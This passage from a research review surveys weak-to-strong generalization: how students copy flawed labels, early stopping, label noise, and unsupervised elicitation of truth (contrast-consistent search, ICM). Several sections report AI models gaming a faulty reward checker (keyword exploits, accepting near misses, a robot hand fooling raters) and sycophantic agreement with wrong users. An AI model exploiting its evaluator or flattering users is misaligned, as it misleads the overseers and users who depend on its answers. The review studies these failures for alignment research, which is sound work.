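|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

With the confidence loss, the student that scored 84% in the earlier PGR example would score about 61%, although the method still gave worthwhile improvements on several tasks.

This is strong evidence that predictable errors can eliminate weak-to-strong generalization, even when the student knows enough to do better. It is weaker evidence about human supervision, because a student supervised by humans would have to work out what its raters think, which may be hard on some questions. Here, the student could always read the supervisor's answer.

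### The task first, the mistakes later

Students learn the task and the supervisor's errors at different speeds. When the supervisor and student were close in size, the student's true accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had seen all the training data once. The student was therefore learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new questions, rather than overfitting in the usual sense of memorising repeated examples.

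How quickly students absorbed the errors depended on the kind of error. Students often improved for a while before they began to absorb a weak model's mistakes. They absorbed errors on the longest prompts much faster. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout.

One likely reason for this order is that most labels are correct and a pretrained student already represents the task, so the first updates mainly strengthen what the correct labels have in common. Similarly, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a simplified student network with abundant data reaches a point in training where it fits every correctly labelled example while its overall training loss is still large.

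Burns and colleagues measured how much students would gain if training stopped at the best moment. PGR was typically about 5 percentage points higher than at the end of training on reward modelling, and 15 points higher on the language tasks. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value.

Burns and colleagues chose the best moment to stop training by using true labels, which they call cheating. A developer without true labels could only check how well the student predicts the supervisor's answers on questions held back from training, and that score can keep rising while the student gets worse. Suppose the supervisor gets 800 of 1,000 such yes-or-no questions right.

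| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Student is right where the supervisor is right | 780 of 800 | 790 of 800 |
| Student is right where the supervisor is wrong | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| True accuracy | 88% | 83% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 88% | 95% |

A developer who relied on the weak labels would choose the later student. On the language tasks, stopping according to true labels gave a PGR about 10 points higher than stopping according to weak ones. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the difference was about 15 points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Changing the objective can therefore provide some of the benefit of early stopping without true labels.

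Theorists disagree about how necessary early stopping is, largely because they assume different amounts of data. In models with unlimited weak labels, a student that can represent its supervisor will eventually copy it perfectly, so it can surpass the supervisor only by stopping early. Oliveira and Paquette show that in their random-feature networks the stopping time can determine whether the student improves quadratically, by less, or not at all. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, which assumes a finite set of labels, a student can surpass its supervisor without stopping early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds one regime in which the student improves only if the number of weak labels falls within a limited range, and another in which a sufficiently wide student benefits from more labels.

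It is harder to say how much of a student's remaining error comes from copying. In the discussion of Davis's dialogue, John Wentworth made a rough estimate from the curves that Burns and colleagues published. When the supervisor was right 60% of the time, the student agreed with about 90% of its right answers and about 70% of its wrong ones. The student was therefore wrong on 6% of all questions where the supervisor was right and on 28% where the supervisor was wrong. Wentworth attributed those 28 points, out of a total of 34, to learning the supervisor's errors.

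Another commenter objected that two models can fail on the same hard questions without one copying the other, and would share many mistakes even if both had learned from true labels. On a selection of the language tasks, strong models trained on true labels averaged 82%. If 82% were the ceiling in Wentworth's example, the student would have been wrong on 18% of questions anyway. The weak labels would then account for about 16 of the 34 points of error, which is much less than Wentworth's figure but still nearly half the total.

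### Why digit classifiers survived mostly wrong labels

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports that an image classifier trained on 100 random labels for every reliable one still recognised 91% of handwritten digits. This result seems to suggest that label errors hardly matter.

With 20 random labels for each reliable one, 21 labels on pictures of a 3 include, on average, three 3s (one reliable and two correct by chance) and two of each other digit. So 18 of the 21 labels are wrong, but "3" is still the most common.

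Rolnick and colleagues then tested whether this was essential. They kept the ratio at 20 to 1 and made one wrong digit more and more common until it appeared as often as the right one. Whether that digit was easily confused with the right one made little difference. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise as long as the right label was more common by at least a small margin, and collapsed as the two became equally common. Wentworth read the published curves as showing a drop from nearly 90% to about 50%.

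In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia uses this experiment to ask why biased human ratings should cause a catastrophe instead of a small loss of performance. Wentworth replied that the result fits the pessimists' account. If a fifth of the pictures of a 1 carry the label "7", a network should learn to give "7" a probability of about 20%. Accuracy depends only on the network's most probable answer, which is still "1". It should stay high while "1" is the more common label, drop to about half when the two labels are equally common, and approach zero when "7" is more common. Yudkowsky's argument concerns cases where people usually choose the wrong label, which Rolnick and colleagues did not test.

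A critic of this view argued that labelling a fifth of the 1s as 7s is a simple, describable error. If students learn such errors, their accuracy should fall steadily as the errors become more common, and it didn't. Wentworth's explanation accounts for this, because a network can learn the error without changing its most probable answer. The error would appear if the network sampled its answers according to their probabilities.

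The critic then pointed to ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs. Accuracy there fell as Rolnick and colleagues added random labels, although the right label was still the most common at every level of noise. If only the most common label mattered, accuracy should have stayed flat. Even a more lenient score, which counts the network as correct if the right label is among its top five guesses, went down.

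Rolnick and colleagues' analysis largely resolves this. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and random labels cancel out only roughly within a batch. When they simulated an infinitely large batch on the digit task, adding noise no longer reduced accuracy. More data also helped. To reach 90% on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 reliable labels with 10 random labels for each reliable one, and about 10,000 with 50. So Wentworth's account describes what happens when data is plentiful, but accuracy falls sooner with less data.

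The experiment is weak evidence about human bias, as Wentworth acknowledged. Its wrong labels depended only on the digit shown, not on the particular picture. In the longest-prompt test of Burns and colleagues, by contrast, the right label can be the most common overall even though every label on a long prompt is wrong. Simplicia's optimism is therefore reasonable only for biases that mislead no more than a minority of raters on every kind of case the student can recognise.

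### The same question in reinforcement learning

More recent experiments have varied the errors in rewards instead of labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training reinforces the answers that pass. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimals, adding various faults to an otherwise perfect checker.

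| Fault in the checker | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Levels off below the normal result |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off below the normal result |
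| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

Random errors only weaken the training signal. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and 50% of correct ones, correct answers are still rewarded more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, explains that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one. When the checker rejected a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and kept improving. When it accepted near misses, the models exploited the error until, by about step 50, nearly every answer passed and little was left to learn from.

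The two keywords had different effects because they came with different habits. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of reasoning that was mostly sound. Models rewarded for "python" began writing something like a program and making up its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that gave wrong results.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a checker whose errors fell unevenly around the right answer caused a collapse, while a version with symmetric errors, and strictly more of them, only caused performance to level off.

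Egashira and colleagues therefore agree with Burns and colleagues that the pattern of errors matters more than their number, but Egashira's models failed differently. A model that writes its own answers can exploit its checker's mistakes, as the robot hand did when it learned to fool its raters, so the checker's error rate can rise during training. Systematic errors can also be less harmful in reinforcement learning, because a model can avoid a format that its checker wrongly rejects, whereas a student can't avoid questions its supervisor has mislabelled.

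### What the error rate leaves open

Li and Cai prove that even exact knowledge of the supervisor's error can be too little to show whether the student will improve on it. In their squared-error setting, let $E$ be the supervisor's error and $A$ the error that the student would have after training on true answers. Depending on how much of the supervisor's error the student can represent, its own error can fall anywhere in the range

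$$A \;\le\; \text{student's error} \;\le\; A + E.$$

If $E$ is 5 and $A$ is 1, the student's error could be anything from 1, a large improvement, to 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average error of 5. The student's error is 3 when the larger part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when the larger part lies inside.

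In both the experiments and the theory, a supervisor's error rate does not by itself determine whether a student will surpass the supervisor. Two groups of raters who are both right 90% of the time could produce very different students, depending on how well each student can predict its raters' errors.

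## How well capable models can predict human errors

Human errors threaten weak-to-strong generalization only if the errors follow patterns, a capable student model can predict them, and training on human labels makes the student repeat them. People might err in regular ways that no current model can predict, and a model might predict an error without repeating it.

### Patterns in what people get wrong

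Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well people catch an AI's mistakes. They asked 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer, revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final judgement. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right; it was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received GPT-4's list of points to check.

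Participants each did sixteen hours of research. Those with the list ended up 73% accurate and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group beat the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting GPT-4's answer every time.

Their research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, so the research helped somewhat. But many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, who couldn't resolve a legal question, had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This is a problem for one of the remedies that Christiano and colleagues suggested, skipping questions on which people aren't confident, because here checking an answer made people more confident in some of their mistakes.

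In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered similar questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while the people using it were right only 69% of the time. People who also read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and most often when they exchanged none. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which can raise accuracy without anyone detecting a mistake.

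Deference makes human errors very predictable. A person who always accepted GPT-4's answers would be wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, and anyone who had those answers could say in advance which 12. The participants didn't defer completely, and they were non-experts working on specialised questions. Experts, or people who answered without seeing GPT-4's answers, would make different mistakes.

Those mistakes would probably still have patterns. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets. When they had people recheck the suspicious labels, they found that most of the errors were systematic. For longer writing tasks, *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) attributes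 the errors people make when short of time mainly to faulty reasoning and social biases rather than random slips.

### Simulating a wrong answer

Predicting a human mistake is harder for current language models than finding the right answer. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) measured this with 1,857 school mathematics questions. Each has four options, and teaching experts wrote the wrong ones to match common misconceptions among pupils. For example, a pupil who thinks the range of a list is its largest number will say the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 17 instead of 27.

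In one test, a model reads a question and a description of a misconception, and has to pick the answer that a pupil with that misconception would give.

| Model | Solves the problem | Picks the pupil's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

Guessing would score 25%, so GPT-4.1 did much better than chance, but it still failed to predict a third of the wrong answers, even with the misconception spelled out. The models that were better at mathematics were mostly better at simulating mistakes too. All four models are now well behind the best, so current ones may do better.

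Ross and Andreas then trained the Llama model to make mistakes more faithfully, without using examples of human errors. The model invented a wrong answer, guessed the misconception behind it, and worked through the problem as a pupil with that misconception. Training gave extra weight to cases where this reproduced the original wrong answer. Accuracy rose only from 40.8% to 44.4%.

Two other tests come closer to what a student would have to do with human labels, because the model isn't told the misconception. In one, GPT-4.1 invented plausible wrong answers, and about 45% of them matched one the experts had written. Keeping only the answers that passed the same consistency check raised this to 49%. In the other, GPT-4.1 inferred a misconception from a wrong answer. It scored 0.271 on a scale where always ranking the right misconception first scores 1 and always ranking it fourth scores 0.25.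 This is far better than chance, since there were 2,587 misconceptions to choose from. Some of the misses may come from the software that matched GPT-4.1's wording to the list.

These figures don't directly measure the risk to weak-to-strong generalization. Experts wrote the wrong answers based on their knowledge of pupils, and these mistakes may be tidier than the ones children make. The models also had to predict errors from general knowledge, whereas a student model in weak-to-strong training sees thousands of its supervisor's labels. It can learn the supervisor's habits from those labels even if it could not have predicted them.

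### How much of the error gets through

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared random label errors with errors that people had made. Their main test used 1,827 tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech. Crowd workers had separately labelled the same words, so Chong and colleagues could replace correct labels with real human mistakes. They then trained DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, with up to 20% of the labels wrong.

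Random errors did little harm, and neither did errors that depended only on the correct label, the kind that Rolnick and colleagues used with handwritten digits. But as Chong and colleagues added more human errors, the model's true accuracy fell steadily. With the more realistic kinds, its accuracy against the flawed labels appeared to rise.

In the hardest version, the model learned from the crowd's majority answers, which disagreed with the experts on 20.5% of words. On new tweets, the model matched the crowd on 89.3% of words and the experts on 82.0%. If the crowd was equally accurate on the new tweets, it was right on 79.5% of words, so the model must have repeated the crowd's mistakes on at least 9.8% of words, or nearly half of those mistakes. The two scores also imply that the model repeated at most about two-thirds of them.

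The model beat its supervisors by only 2.5 percentage points. The same kind of model reached 93.8% when only 5% of its training labels were wrong, so this gain is a PGR of at most about 0.17. This resembles the poor results that Burns and colleagues got on reward modelling, where the labels also ultimately reflect human judgement. However, some of the crowd's "mistakes" may have been different conventions for labelling odd words in tweets, which a model could learn easily.

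Northcutt and colleagues tested whether larger models repeat more labeling errors. They ran 34 existing image classifiers on 1,428 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each picture, a majority of reviewers had agreed on a better label than the original. None of the pictures had been in the training data, so a classifier could not have memorized the original wrong label and could give it only by making the same kind of mistake.

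| Classifier | Gave the original wrong label | Gave the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch version) | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras version) | 14.9% | 66.8% |
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% |

Of the 34 models, NASNet-large was the most accurate on these pictures by the original labels, and ResNet-18 was the least accurate. By the corrected labels, ResNet-18 ranked first and NASNet-large 29th. NASNet-large got 230 more pictures wrong than ResNet-18 did, and it gave the original wrong label on 187 more pictures, so repeating the original labeling errors accounts for most of the difference.

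The trend is real but irregular. AlexNet, an old and weak classifier, scored lowest on the corrected labels. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, but their scores differ by almost 7 points, so size isn't the only factor. The choice of pictures may also have exaggerated the trend. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels, and they included a picture only if that network predicted a different label and reviewers agreed with it. This leaves out errors that the ResNet-50 had learned, and probably favours classifiers that resemble it.

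Northcutt and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Larger classifiers may have learned more of the errors in the training labels, or their designers may have tuned them to score well on the flawed test labels. The larger classifiers are still better in ordinary use, because few pictures have wrong labels. ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if the share of mislabelled pictures rose from about 3% to 9%.

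*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning a language model on mistaken human supervision can make it imitate human mistakes and perform worse than it did before. This is worse than a low PGR, because training on the labels has removed some of the ability it was supposed to elicit.

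*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested pretrained models on guessing a blogger's gender from their writing, a task on which such models already far surpass people. Giving a model human-labelled examples in its prompt did not bring out its full ability. The model may have imitated the labellers' errors, or the examples may have been too noisy to be useful.

### Why larger students can copy less or more

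Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend in their main experiments. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes and their training wasn't stopped early. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find it hard to learn the errors of other, smaller models from a limited amount of fine-tuning. Earlier research on distillation, which trains one network to match another's outputs, had found something similar.

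The trend is partly due to the larger students knowing more. On a yes-or-no question that the supervisor gets wrong, a student agrees with the supervisor exactly when the student is also wrong. A student that knows more will be wrong less often, so it will agree with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes even if it is no worse at imitation.

Suppose a student has learned to recognise and copy a share $k$ of its supervisor's mistakes. On the others it uses its own knowledge, and is wrong with probability $m$. It will then agree with a share

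$$k + (1-k)\,m$$

of the supervisor's mistakes. Making a student larger should lower $m$, because it knows more, but may raise $k$, because it can learn more complicated patterns. The table gives some invented numbers.

| Student and supervisor | Mistakes copied ($k$) | Wrong on the others ($m$) | Agreement with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small student, small-model supervisor | 10% | 50% | 55% |
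| Large student, small-model supervisor | 15% | 30% | about 40% |
| Large student, human supervisor | 50% | 30% | 65% |

The larger student copies more of the small-model supervisor's mistakes, but it agrees with fewer of them overall because its extra knowledge helps it avoid others. When the supervisor is human, the same student copies so many mistakes that this knowledge no longer makes up for the copying.

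There is good reason to expect a higher $k$ with human supervisors. Training gives a large model little incentive to learn the limits of a small model's abilities, but pretraining on human text has already taught it many common human mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that simple training on human labels might therefore produce only human-level answers, despite the trend in their own results.

The amount of training also matters. The ImageNet classifiers learned what the categories meant from the flawed labels themselves, whereas the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments already knew a lot about their tasks and saw comparatively few labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found significant overfitting to wrong labels on mathematics problems, even with another model as supervisor, and attributes this to the strong models' ability to fit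 whatever labels they receive.

The trend Burns and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence that larger models will copy human errors less. The evidence from human labels points the other way, but it comes from older and much smaller models, and only the ImageNet study compares models of different sizes. Nobody has shown how the tendency to copy human errors changes with size in large pretrained language models.

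### Subtracting a known error

An error that a model can predict should also be easier to correct. If a student model has learned both the true answer and how its raters' labels differ from it, developers could try to keep the true answer and discard the raters' errors. But they can't tell from the labels alone which part of what the model learned is the error.

To find wrong labels, Chong and colleagues trained a model on the flawed labels, then ranked new examples by the probability the model gave their labels, lowest first. When 5% of the labels were wrong, checking the top 10% of examples found 88% of the errors. Language models that had learned the task better also found more errors. But on the crowd's majority answers, checking the top 41% found only 65% of the errors, while a random check of that size would have found 41%. The method tends to miss a wrong label if the model has learned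 to predict it, so it works worst on the predictable errors that matter most for imitation.

Another approach is to predict which labels are reliable. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that learns when to trust a weak teacher and passes only the trusted labels on to the student. On general-knowledge questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, the students nearly matched students trained on true labels and sometimes did better. So a teacher's errors can be regular enough for a filter to prevent most of the harm they would do to the student. To filter human labels this way, developers would need evidence of when people are right on the hard questions, and they lack it. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* warns that discarding wrong labels can also lower the quality of the remaining questions, and that students then do badly on hard ones.

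Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the flawed feedback but tell the model how flawed it is by describing, in each training prompt, the evaluator who will judge the answer. After training, they prompt the model with a description of a better evaluator than any described during training, hoping the model will leave out the behaviour that only poor evaluators rewarded.

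They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, received a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to judge whether the answer was correct. If it was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and $s$ points for agreeing, where $s$ measured how suggestible the evaluator was and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. Agreeing therefore earned more points than honesty when $s$ was above 1 and fewer when it was below 1. If the values of $s$ were evenly spread, the two earned the same on average, so a model with no information about $s$ had nothing to gain from pointing out mistakes.

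| Training | Sycophantic errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Accurate descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last row averages nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Six learned to respond to the description, and three remained sycophantic. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six averaged around 10%. The method can therefore work well, but a developer couldn't rely on a single run without a way to check the answers. The task also suited the method. The model was sycophantic before training, so the experiment shows that accurate descriptions helped it overcome an existing fault, but not that they prevented it from learning a new one. About half of the training examples already gave a higher reward for honesty, so the model only had to learn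 which half to follow.

Harris and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant, along with descriptions of that bias, and then asked it to write for an unbiased evaluator. Another language model rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without the descriptions and 82.0% for the original model. Describing the bias therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handed results.

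In both experiments, Harris and colleagues had created the bias and could describe it accurately. Developers could also describe known weaknesses of human raters, but not a bias that nobody has noticed. They could instead label raters by general reliability, from novice to expert, and ask the model for answers that would satisfy someone more reliable than any of those raters. The model might respond with the truth, or with what it predicts an excellent human judge would believe. In the vault story, an excellent judge who watched the video would still mistake the glass copy for the diamond.

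## Whether truth stands out among the features a model has learned

A student that can predict its raters' mistakes may also represent the right answers. Whether it learns from flawed labels to give those answers or to reproduce the mistakes depends on salience, meaning how readily training picks up a feature the model already represents, compared with other features that fit the labels. Optimists expect truth to be salient in large pretrained models. Burns and colleagues left a good definition of salience as an open question in their weak-to-strong study, and researchers have measured several different things under that name.

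### What salience could mean

One measure of how much truth stands out is linear readability, or how well a linear probe of a model's activations can tell true statements from false ones. If the probe succeeds, the model represents truth, or something correlated with it, in a simple form. Another measure is how little training or prompting it takes to elicit the feature. Researchers can also compare features directly by giving the model data that several of them fit and seeing which one it learns.

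Weak-to-strong training most resembles a competition between features, and a feature can be easy to read without winning. A feature that reads as truth may also be something else. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements at each layer of a model. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but those from layers 4 to 10 got statements containing "not" almost exactly backwards. That would happen if a probe had learned to detect, for example, whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, which they do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers did much better on statements containing "not".

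*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers that use only a statement's wording. Probes trained on number comparisons scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where wording alone scored 0.49, so the probes had detected something more general than wording. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" ones, scoring 0.55 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.07 with a 13-billion-parameter one, where their answers were almost always wrong.

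### Looking for truth without labels

If truth is salient enough, researchers should be able to find it without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with contrast-consistent search. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so that one version was true and the other false. They recorded the model's activations for both versions, then subtracted the "Yes" average from each "Yes" activation and the "No" average from each "No" activation, so that a probe couldn't just detect the last word.

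The probe gives the two versions probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+,\, p^-\}^2.$$

The consistency term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence term penalizes this by being small only when at least one probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

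The method sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. When Burns and Ye's team evaluated it, they labeled the groups in whichever way gave the higher accuracy. Across five models and ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

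The probes also needed little data, and sometimes worked with a single pair of statements. A simpler method, using the direction along which the paired activations differ most, scored 70.1%. Both results suggest that something closely related to truth was prominent in these models, at least on these datasets.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which works with a model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for a set of labels with a high score on

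$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions},$$

where $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$ and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Suppose the labels mark "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true. The model can then predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is also true, because both fit its concept of harmlessness. The labels would also be predictable if they marked every claim as true, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking both a claim and its reverse as true.

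There are too many possible sets of labels to try every one, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. Researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
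|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Which blogger is male? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

People scored about 60% on the blogger task. The TruthfulQA result matters most because the dataset is built around common misconceptions. Labels based on what people believe should also be coherent, yet ICM mostly found the true labels. However, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* couldn't rule out that the Llama models had seen the test material in pretraining.

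Anthropic researchers also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Judged by another reward model, the assistant did as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and coding.

ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to that preference. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which ICM and similar methods succeed when the pretrained model's prior is a good approximation to the process that generated the data. Coherence methods therefore still need a good prior, as does a student choosing between two answer keys.

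### Making the right answer easier to find

In the weak-to-strong study, Burns and colleagues tried to make a task more salient before the student saw any weak labels. They fine-tuned models to predict the text of the conversations and responses in their reward-modelling data, without using the human preferences between responses. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even after they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Adding early stopping based on true labels brought PGR to about 30–40%. Some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the models could have learned something about good answers from the text.

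They also tested whether training on weak labels makes the true answer easier to predict with a linear probe. The table gives average accuracy on some of the language tasks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on true labels, with the original model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels, mistakes included, closed 60% of the gap between the original probe and full fine-tuning on true labels. The 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers after the same training. So the student's activations contained more of the truth than its answers did. Burns and colleagues cite a similar finding from earlier research, where models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well.

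A developer could use this by training on plentiful weak labels and then fitting a probe to a smaller number of correct ones. But the probe still needs correct labels, and the experiment doesn't show how few would be enough. The experiment also covered only the final layer. In the 2022 work on contrast-consistent search, middle layers sometimes worked better, so the 72% may understate how readable the answers were at the start.

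### When an opinion is more prominent

Contrast-consistent search can provably find arbitrary features. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words, both loss terms are zero if the probe outputs $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. A linear probe may not be able to express every such feature, so what the method finds in practice depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

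In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

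They then replaced the random words with a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her judgment, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods all found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned version of another model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

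A subtler test left Alice's opinion on each question unstated. In the worked examples, Alice disliked capitalism and so misclassified texts about companies, but classified other texts correctly. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, though they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. The two simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

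Farquhar and colleagues caution that their probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the film-review test, a probe could have been checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt. But they still expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps predict internet text, and they use this to argue against the hope that only a handful of features behave like truth.

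*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence that belief and truth are separate features. The direction of a probe for what people in a given era believed was nearly at right angles to that of a truth probe. The paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

### A wider test of competing features

Canavan and colleagues tested more methods on more realistic data in February 2026. They assumed that a developer has a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of a hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one. For the easy task they used statements about which of two numbers is larger.

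| Method | How it works | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Researchers ask the model directly | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's earlier answers serve as examples in the next prompt, over several rounds | None |
| Contrast-consistent search | A probe minimises the two loss terms | None |
| Principal component | A probe uses the direction along which paired activations differ most | None |
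| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe learns from the number comparisons | Easy task |
| Combined probe | A probe learns from the number comparisons and the two loss terms together | Easy task |
| Ensembles | 128 or 256 probes vote, with weights set by consensus or by performance on the easy task | None, or easy task |

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared ICM with simpler methods in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* to see which parts of it mattered, and bootstrapping gave labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. Canavan and colleagues also included random baselines, and ceilings that used true labels.

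In the arithmetic test, a model saw a school mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and had to judge which was better. One of the solutions, chosen at random, had an extra feature. In the version that tested for sycophancy, the prompt included a line in which a professor gave that solution's answer. In other versions, the solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, or was rewritten in the past or future tense.

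The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and a change of tense by at most 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

Two other datasets also contained competing features. One of them, LIAR, consists of political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the researchers asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. The same was true when they asked about correctness, except for the ensembles of principal components.

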